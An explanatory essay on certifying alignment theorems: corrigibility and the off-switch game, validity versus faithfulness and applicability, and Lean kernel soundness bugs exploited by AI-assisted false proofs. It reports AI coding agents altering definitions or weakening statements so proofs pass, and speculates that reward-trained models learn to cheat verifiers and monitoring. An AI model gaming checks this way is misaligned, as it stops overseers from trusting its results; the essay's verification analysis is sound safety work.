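# Who could certify that a theoretical alignment result is correct and applies

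## What a certificate for an alignment theorem would have to say

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it, and try to correct the problems they find. A smaller part is mathematical. A theoretical alignment result is a theorem that an AI system meeting stated conditions will have some safety property, such as letting its operators shut it down.

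Suppose governments have halted the training of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) because nobody could give good reason to think the next generation would stay under human control. A laboratory then presents a theorem about the system it wants to train and asks to start again. Most of the officials who must make the resumption decision (whether to restart training or deployment) cannot follow the proof. They will want a certifier, a person or body that publicly states that the result holds and is accountable for that statement if it is wrong.

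The time a certifier would have depends on the kind of halt. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, described two kinds: a last-minute pause of at least a few months, in which laboratories move resources from capabilities to safety, and a treaty for a longer slowdown across several countries. Irving thinks the training methods that work for alignment may well be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, which would make them hard for competing laboratories to adopt. Someone might produce a theorem about such a method during either kind of halt, but a few months would leave a certifier little time to examine it.

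A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion holds". Its proof derives the conclusion from the assumptions by the rules of logic, but gives no reason to believe the assumptions themselves. Pythagoras's theorem, for instance, assumes a flat surface. A triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles and three equal sides, so the squares on two sides cannot add up to the square on the third. The proof is still correct, but the theorem doesn't apply to triangles on a globe.

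### Corrigibility

The safety property most often at issue is corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by its authorised overseers. Researchers have turned this general idea into several definitions that do not agree.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out three versions of the shutdown requirement. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when these break. Thornley's later, narrower version requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage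 its own shutdown. It applies the remaining requirements only in specified circumstances.

Specialists also disagree about particular cases. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Max Harms (2026) considers an agent that watches its only overseer die. Harms used to think a corrigible agent would leave a note and shut down, but now thinks it should stop acting on the world and keep listening, because people can more easily correct a mistaken agent that can still hear them.

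### The off-switch game

Shutdown is a problem because most goals give a machine a reason to avoid it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He co-wrote the best-known mathematical answer, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which reduces the question to one human, one robot and one decision.

The robot has an action in mind, and the action is worth some amount U to the human. U may be negative. The human knows U. The robot has only a belief about it, which is a set of possible values with a probability for each, but its goal is to get the human as much value as it can. The robot moves first and has three options:

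- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off. This yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either permits the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human permits the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

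Since the robot does not know U, it has to compare averages over its belief. Write E[·] for such an average. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the best the robot can do without the human is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The proof that deferring is never worse takes three lines:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
2. Averaging preserves this order, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0.
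3. A number at least as large as each of two others is at least as large as the greater of them. So E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a robot gives probability 0.9 to U = +10 and probability 0.1 to U = −20. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the action when U = −20. The robot does better by deferring even though it is 90% sure that its action is good. The gain of 2 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

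Economists know this reasoning as the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero. It learns nothing about U from a switch that lightning throws at random. With the numbers above, waiting to see whether lightning strikes, at even odds, is worth 3.5, and a robot pursuing the human's good would disable that switch.

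How much the robot gains by deferring depends on its uncertainty about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain is strictly positive only if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the robot is certain that U = +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no reason under the theorem to prefer either.

A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem in the standard form for games of incomplete information. Nature first draws the value of U, and only the human sees it.

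### Four claims under one signature

Now imagine that the laboratory's theorem is the off-switch theorem, and that a certifier signs a statement that "the result holds". That signature would cover four separate claims:

- **Validity:** the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions by correct steps.
- **Faithfulness:** the formal statement that somebody proved says what the announced result says.
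- **Applicability:** the assumptions are true, or close enough to true, of the actual system and its surroundings.
- **Sufficiency:** the conclusion, if it holds of the system, removes the danger that prompted the halt.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. To see how validity can fail alone, suppose the laboratory announces that deferring is always strictly better than acting, and its formal statement matches the announcement. Suppose too that the game describes the robot and the human accurately, and that a strict preference for deferring would satisfy everyone. The proof is still wrong if it omits the case of a robot that is certain of U, for which the two options tie. Fixing it requires an extra assumption about the robot's doubt, which the 2016 paper includes.

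Errors do get into print, even in short and widely read papers. The paper has a corollary about a robot that knows U for certain, and the proof sketch swaps the two cases of the formula for the gain from deferring. If U is −5 and the human would wrongly let the action through three times in ten, the printed formula gives a gain of 3.5, but the correct answer is a loss of 1.5. The same error recurs in the proof of the next theorem. It is harmless, because swapping the cases back repairs both arguments. Finding such errors is work for mathematicians and logicians, and it requires no experience with neural networks. Increasingly, it is also work for proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in them by people or AI systems.

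Faithfulness fails if the laboratory announces that its robot is corrigible in Soares's sense. The robot in the game has no move that would let it deceive the human or repair a broken switch, so the theorem does not address two of the three things Soares and colleagues asked for. The proof may be correct, the assumptions may be true, and full corrigibility may be enough to end the halt, but nobody has proved full corrigibility.

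The gap can be harder to see once the theorem is in computer code, because somebody has to define "robot", "human" and "defer" there. If every robot meets the definition of "defers", Lean will accept a proof that this robot defers. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal to put existing safety theorems into Lean, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. It adds that no robust tools exist for checking statements the way Lean checks proofs. Slides on large-scale formalisation published by the Topos Institute (2026) likewise list "Is the formalization the same?" and "Ensuring the proof proves" as separate challenges. Whoever judges whether the formal statement is faithful has to read the formal language fluently and know what alignment researchers mean by their words, and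 few people can do both.

The off-switch theorem looks weakest on applicability. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games in which a robot learns from a human what she wants. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three of the theorem's assumptions, which are that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty. Dropping the first alone breaks the result. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action may be good, so a robot that maximises the human's value stays on and asks about the other one. The essay then repairs the result by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". Without the other two assumptions, a robot may overrule a human who often errs and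 may skip questions when the penalty for asking is too high.

The game also rests on a deeper assumption, that the robot's goal is the human's good. A builder would have to make that true. *Corrigibility*, an explanatory article, describes an agent that is unsure of its objective and learns it by a flawed process. The agent gives people opiates. When they resist, it "updates" and gives them stimulants, and it still resists any attempt to turn it off. It is uncertain about its objective, as the theorem requires, but its uncertainty does not include the possibility that its designers got the learning process wrong.

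So the judges of applicability must include people with access to the trained system and people who study how such systems learn, and even they may not be enough. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches an informal theorem about an AI whose goal is to be shut down, and which can reach the button only by breaking out of an inner box. The theorem's conclusion is that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, because a weaker one will already have broken out, pressed the button and given warning. The paper lists the assumptions this needs: the builders have anticipated every dangerous capability, capabilities do not jump upward too fast, the AI pursues the goal its builders intended, and people do not push ahead after a shutdown. Engineers can give evidence on jumps in capability, but they have no special authority on whether a company or a government would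 stop after a warning, which is a question about institutions.

Even if the proof is valid and faithful and every assumption holds, the theorem may not be sufficient for the purpose of the halt. U is the value of the action to one particular human. Suppose she wants to release a pathogen, and the action is worth +10 to her. The robot defers, she permits the release, and the theorem holds. So the theorem helps if governments ordered the halt because they feared losing control of AI systems, but not if they feared what people would do with obedient ones. A certifier can't judge sufficiency unless whoever ordered the halt wrote down its purpose.

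Even for loss of control, corrigibility may be the wrong target. In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), Ryan Carey pointed to a paper arguing that corrigibility "is not quite what we need for a safety guarantee", and that researchers should aim for shutdown instructability, which includes obeying an instruction to shut down. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, however, several incorrigible agents disobey that instruction but still avert an immediate catastrophe, because they merely pause and wait for more information. Deciding how much safety is enough requires risk analysts, who can say which dangers remain, and officials who answer to the public for accepting them.

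A certifier could honestly certify one of the four claims without certifying the others. A mathematician who has checked the three-line proof above can vouch for its validity without having any opinion about robots. But the public may hear "experts have confirmed the theorem" and assume that the experts confirmed all four claims.

### Where the theorems come from

No theorem strong enough for the imagined laboratory exists. The published results are conditional and mostly concern small models, and some are negative. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) opens with a no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its model, switching off earns zero reward from then on, tampering with the reward signal earns more than twice the best ordinary reward at every later step, and some states that humans regard as catastrophic carry a positive reward.

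Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes requested through designated channels, without loss of performance. Harms, who runs a fund for this research, awarded Hudson's work a prize and called it perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but added that none of the year's publications was a huge leap (Harms (2026), *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). A neighbouring problem is scalable oversight, the main laboratories' shared plan to have AI models help supervise their own training as they grow stronger. Asked by 80,000 Hours what theory could offer, Irving said that nobody can currently prove that this would work even in a toy setting.

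Several new institutes hope to change this, including Resolution, a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. It brings together researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes part of its funding. The founders want to find guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can, "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". They do not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks directly, so they expect to fall short on applicability and plan to make up some of the difference with experiments.

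The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) models its approach on modern cryptography, where researchers define exactly what "secure" means and then prove that a scheme meets the definition under explicit assumptions. Its founders, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, plan to include economists and lawyers because "no single discipline sees the whole picture". The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman co-founded in September 2026, will start its first full research semester in January 2027. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will bypass academic peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs. That gets ideas out quickly, but decision-makers may receive some theorems that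 no journal referee has read.

AI systems will probably write many of the proofs. Irving's reason is that a computer can check a proof automatically, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success that most alignment research lacks. AI systems already write such proofs in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026.

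The organisation Resolution has done something similar, with alignment in view, for Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities. Roughly, the theorem lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or self-crossings with a smooth one, in a controlled way. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, one researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, a readable outline and a 112-page version that broke the published proof into small steps. An orchestrating agent then ran the project and set other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on track. The project took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in computing charges, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

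Resolution wants this proof for singular learning theory, which uses the geometry of a network's errors during training to study how the network will behave on new inputs. The organisation has already used the code to extend parts of that theory, but this is not a safety theorem, and getting from there to a statement about shutdown would take much more work. The proof cost $135,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of Resolution's grant. Checked proofs have become cheap to produce, but the cost of judging whether a proof's assumptions fit a real system has not fallen comparably.

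A checked proof also does not come with a trustworthy account of what it proves. On 6 December 2026, the mathematicians Bhatt and Kollár released 4.5 million lines of Lean code from an anonymous sender (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code contains a proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, number systems that Hironaka's theorem does not cover. It compiled on their computer over several days. Meanwhile, a language model read the code and wrote explanations of some of the results. Bhatt and Kollár posted these too, warning that they did not guarantee that the explanations were correct or matched the code.

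## What a machine check of a proof establishes

A mathematician who reports that a proof "compiled in Lean", as Bhatt and Kollár did of their 4.5 million lines, is claiming that the proof is valid. How far a certifier can rely on that claim depends on how Lean works and on whether the proof's author was trying to make Lean accept an invalid proof.

### From a written proof to the kernel

In Lean, the first line of the off-switch proof, that max(U, 0) is at least U, looks like this:

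```
theorem defer_at_least_act (U : ℝ) : U ≤ max U 0 :=
  le_max_left U 0
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and states that any real number U is at most the larger of U and 0. The second line proves this by taking a general theorem from Lean's library, that any number a is at most the larger of a and b, and applying it to U and 0.

Lean is based on type theory, a kind of logic in which every object has a type. For example, the number 7 has the type "natural number". Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out its type and compares that type with the statement. Here, substituting U and 0 for a and b gives U ≤ max(U, 0), which matches. If the laboratory had claimed the strict version, U < max(U, 0), the two would differ and Lean would reject the proof.

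Nobody writes a long Lean proof directly as a proof term, which is a complete derivation with every step spelled out. People and AI systems write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression, and a program called the elaborator turns these into a proof term. The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own programs (metaprogramming), so Lean is designed not to rely on it being correct. The finished proof term goes to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks the term from scratch and should reject it if the elaborator has made a mistake.

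That leaves four things to trust: the kernel itself, the axioms, the software that runs the kernel, and the hardware.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects become equal once they are grouped into classes, and that one can always pick an element from a nonempty collection. But anyone can declare more axioms. A laboratory could add the axiom that every trained robot defers, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof that the laboratory's robot defers. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so anyone who checks the list can easily spot the added one.

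The rules of the logic might also contradict one another, in which case a flawless kernel could still accept a proof of something false. Thomas Hales, who led the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, discusses this risk in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of Lean's family, and a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore produce a contradiction in the extended set theory. Hales finds this somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that programmers implemented the logic correctly.

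The security firm Trail of Bits found a fault in the software around Lean's kernel while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem on screen beside Lean's usual marks for a checked proof. The error was in low-level code for cutting up strings of text, not in the kernel's rules, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

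### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Some researchers hope that machine checking will make it unnecessary to trust whoever wrote a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that proofs are much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs to search grows exponentially with their length, while a verifier for Metamath, another proof language, has only 300 lines of code and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. So people can ask a powerful AI system for a proof of safety, check it on reliable hardware, and trust the result whatever the system's aims. Tegmark and Omohundro would also require powerful hardware to run only programs that come with such a proof.

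The argument is right about proofs, but an AI system that cannot prove a falsehood may still get a program to accept one. The argument works only if the checker has no exploitable bugs, the author can't tamper with the checker or the statement, and the proofs remain feasible to check.

If the author is honest, those conditions are easy to meet. An honest author doesn't look for holes in the kernel and is unlikely to hit one by accident, and the kernel catches ordinary slips. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code.

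An AI system whose alignment is in doubt is a different kind of author. Lean's developers have built a tool for such cases, first for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean's *Comparator* works from two files. A certifier who used it would write the first, the Challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and a placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should go. The laboratory would supply the second, the Solution file, with the same statement and a real proof. The certifier would also list the permitted axioms. Comparator then takes these steps:

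1. It builds the Challenge file in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer, and exports the result as plain data.
2. It builds and exports the Solution file in the same way. The sandbox matters most here, because building Lean code can run programs that the laboratory wrote.
3. It compares the two exports. Every definition on which the statement depends has to be the same in both, so a laboratory that had quietly redefined "defers" would fail.
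4. It checks the axioms behind the proof against the permitted list. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so a proof with a gap fails too.
5. It runs the whole exported solution through Lean's kernel again.
6. If the certifier asks for it, a second kernel called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, checks the same data.

A proof that passes the check proves the statement in the Challenge file, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. This guarantee holds only if the certifier controls the Challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the laboratory's code beforehand, since that code could have altered the Challenge file. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must also work. Lean's kernel must be correct or, if the certifier also uses nanoda, at least one of the two must be.

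A certifier also has to write the whole statement, including its definitions. Comparator lets the Challenge file leave some definitions for the solver to fill in, and its documentation gives an example of how that can go wrong. If a solver is asked for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false", it can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Similarly, a laboratory free to define "safe" could choose a definition that makes its result trivial to prove.

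### The failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the condition about kernels failed, for both kernels at once.

Rocq, an older proof assistant called Coq until 2025, had soundness bugs before Lean did. Its developers have long kept a public list of critical ones, including some they have not fixed. AI has let people find such bugs more quickly.

Two published reports describe such bugs. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a fault in the part of the kernel that checks that recursive definitions terminate. Without that check, a circular proof can appear to establish anything. The other report, in a bug tracker run by Red Hat (2026), concerns a consistency check that stayed off after it should have come back on. Rocq's status command still listed the check as active, and the command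 that lists a proof's axioms showed none for the resulting false proof. A certifier who relied on both commands would have seen nothing wrong. According to the report, no fix was available.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug was harmless to anyone using Comparator, because exploiting it required running a program in the same process as the kernel.

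Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. This seems to be true, but nobody has proved it in nearly a century. Kumar's code had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

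On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's original developer, covers the rest of the story. Lean's team had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of data-type definition. nanoda did check that part but omitted a different check. The disproof used both faults at once, so the part that Lean didn't check also passed the old version of nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before the report on Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

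In the notes published with the fix, Lean (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit this bug even through Comparator, and urges users to update nanoda as well. De Moura draws the milder conclusion that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs.

Adding a second kernel makes it much less likely that an accidentally flawed proof will be accepted. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, only about one flawed proof in a million would pass both. But this arithmetic assumes that the proof was not designed to exploit the faults. An author who is looking for faults needs only one in each kernel and a proof that exploits both, and Kumar's disproof shows that such a proof can exist.

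The kernels may not be independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate program, but its code for handling the faulty definitions was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes these problems more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) points out that systems such as HOL Light build recursive definitions and data types from a few basic rules, outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in that work can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles such definitions directly, and the July bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson thinks anyone who cares most about soundness should use HOL Light or HOL4, or better still Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own proof of correctness.

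Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers, and wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case of one catching an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura reported some. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. So a second checker does help, though it failed in the one case where somebody had built a whole false proof around its weakness. According to later notes from Lean, some of the kernel bugs it has since fixed would have affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker.

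People might not have noticed that the theorem was false if it had been less famous. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts suspicious experts within hours. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, everyone who reviewed Kumar's code, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it was cheating. Kumar was not really trying to hide it, since the stunt was part of the launch of a company that uses Candle. A theorem that a robot will defer to its operators might attract less suspicion, because it would surprise nobody and many people would want it to be true.

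The same essay announces a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-written proof of a significant result passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it, and they still need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be in the statement or in Lean. Max reasons that AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards tend to learn to cheat. A model that had learned to beat both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too.

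Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects cheating but thinks experts would spot it quickly. The code needed for a hack stands out, and a reviewer can re-examine the exported proof in many ways without running any of the attacker's code. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz code produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean. Thomas does worry about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof.

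Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, has so far seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). A certifier should give this little weight, because an attack that worked would look like an ordinary successful proof.

### The developers' reply

After the Collatz episode, some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, since the exploit depended on it. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself. Lean's developers chose instead to add more kernels, test them in public, and prove one of them correct.

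The public test is Lean's Kernel Arena, which had about 36 checkers by early December 2026. Each is tested on 97 invalid proofs it should reject and 150 valid ones it should accept. The official kernel and several others judged all of them correctly, while some of the lowest-ranked checkers accepted invalid proofs. The arena is a good way to keep old bugs from coming back, because the exploits people find go into the test set. It can't show that a checker would withstand an exploit nobody has thought of yet.

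A proof about the checker could show that. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. According to De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), "consistent" here means that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all of them can be interpreted as true statements about sets. "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, provided that set theory is free of contradictions.

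In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. People checked its validity with con-leche, Breitner's new kernel, in what was the kernel's first famous case.

The consistency proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that both programs accept is well protected against compiler bugs.

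This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A hole in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof. That would matter only if the proof relied on the hole and con-leche also had a bug that an attacker could exploit.

Lean 4.35, released in October, includes four additional kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron), and a single command checks a proof with all four and the official one. Five acceptances are weaker evidence than five independent checks would be, because con-ron is a translation of con-leche and lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. The kernels with proofs behind them also don't handle every valid proof, and con-leche declined to judge 6 of the arena's 150. Still, a forger in July had to find one gap in each of two ordinary programs, and would now also have to get the forged proof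 past two kernels whose shared algorithm has a proof of consistency.

### Thirteen million lines

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument also needs checking to stay cheap. For the off-switch theorem it would take moments. AI-written proofs can be much larger.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people have built since 2017, has 2.5 million. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

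A government could easily afford such a machine, and checking the proof was still far less work than writing it. But Buzzard had to rely on a computer provided by the company whose proof he was checking. Nobody has suggested that this affected the result, and it hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would matter for a theorem that would let the company resume training. Comparator's guarantee depends on the operating system and hardware, so a certifier who borrows both from the applicant is trusting the applicant.

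Size is a more serious problem for the additional kernels. They check an exported copy of the proof, and the export of Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes. If exports grow in proportion to the code, the export of the Fermat proof would be about 30 gigabytes. According to de Moura, the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to projects this large. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some users are proposing libraries of over a billion. His team is working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

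Until that work succeeds, the longest proofs, which most need independent checking, are the least likely to get it. Five kernels and a patient human reader can check a short proof. If an AI system writes a proof of 13 million lines, only the official kernel may check it, and no person will read it through. A certifier could reasonably refuse a safety proof too large for external checkers and ask the laboratory for a shorter one. Shortening is sometimes possible. Hales mentions a formal proof on packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was cut from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

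### What the certifier could sign

A successful check would support a statement along these lines:

> The proof with the attached digital fingerprint proves the theorem stated in the attached file, using only the three standard axioms. We checked the proof with Comparator on our own computer, using Lean 4.35.0 and the listed library versions. The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the proof, each in its listed version.

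The version numbers are needed because Lean changes. A 2026 book review on the blog Computational Complexity recalls that, for years, definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next. *The Footprint Moved*, on the personal website Artificial Wasteland, gives a small example. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms behind a one-line theorem, but Lean 4.36.0 lists three for the same file because it proves one of the underlying facts differently. The theorem is still true, but a certificate that named two axioms would no longer match Lean's output.

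If the proof was too large for the additional kernels to check, the statement would have to name only the official kernel. An official reading it could then see that the certificate depends on a single program. A program of this kind accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July.

The statement covers only validity, so it includes the formal theorem without an English description. Someone who adds "therefore the system is safe to switch on" is making the other three claims without having checked them.

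The certifier should also keep the exported proof and publish it if possible, so that when someone finds the next soundness bug, anyone can run the old proof through the repaired kernels. Most proofs will pass again. If one doesn't, the certifier should withdraw the certificate until someone can explain why, even if training has already restarted.

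## Whether the theorem proved is the theorem announced

Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, both written in code. It can't check faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement matches the announced result. The announcement is in English, and its meaning depends on how alignment researchers use words such as "agent", "resist" and "shutdown". In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) train AI systems to translate mathematics into Lean. They note that Lean can certify that the code is well formed and the proof is complete, but that checking whether the formal theorem matches the original "requires a judge".

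Kevin Buzzard gives a short example on the Xena Project blog, which amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

A Lean definition might be meant to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3, but let x, y and z be any natural numbers. The statement is then false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a false statement can be well formed.

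This mistake would soon come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each kind, based on the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Another swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large. That is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. A finished proof is therefore evidence that the statement is not too strong, but not that it is strong enough.

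AI systems often make their statements too weak. According to Jana and colleagues, most systems that write Lean learn from whether Lean accepts their code, a check that never compares the code with the English. They cite a test on research-level mathematics in which the best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time but had the right meaning only 11.2% of the time. The instructions to the AI system in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) include the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" as a warning against weakening a claim to get a proof through.

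### Lean code beside a paper

Sometimes a certifier can tell that a formal statement is the wrong one just by reading it. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 papers. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formal versions.

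One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI put the formal statement in a folder of challenges for Comparator, the checking tool from the previous section. Comparator could correctly accept the proof, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title would believe that a computer had checked the conjecture. Buzzard has no reason to think that the other theorems in the release have a similar mismatch, but nobody has yet checked them for one systematically.

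Other statements take much longer to read. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of code, because the mathematics library Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that all the building blocks of finite groups are on a certain list. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix the statement's meaning, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

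Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were so loose that extra groups qualified, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

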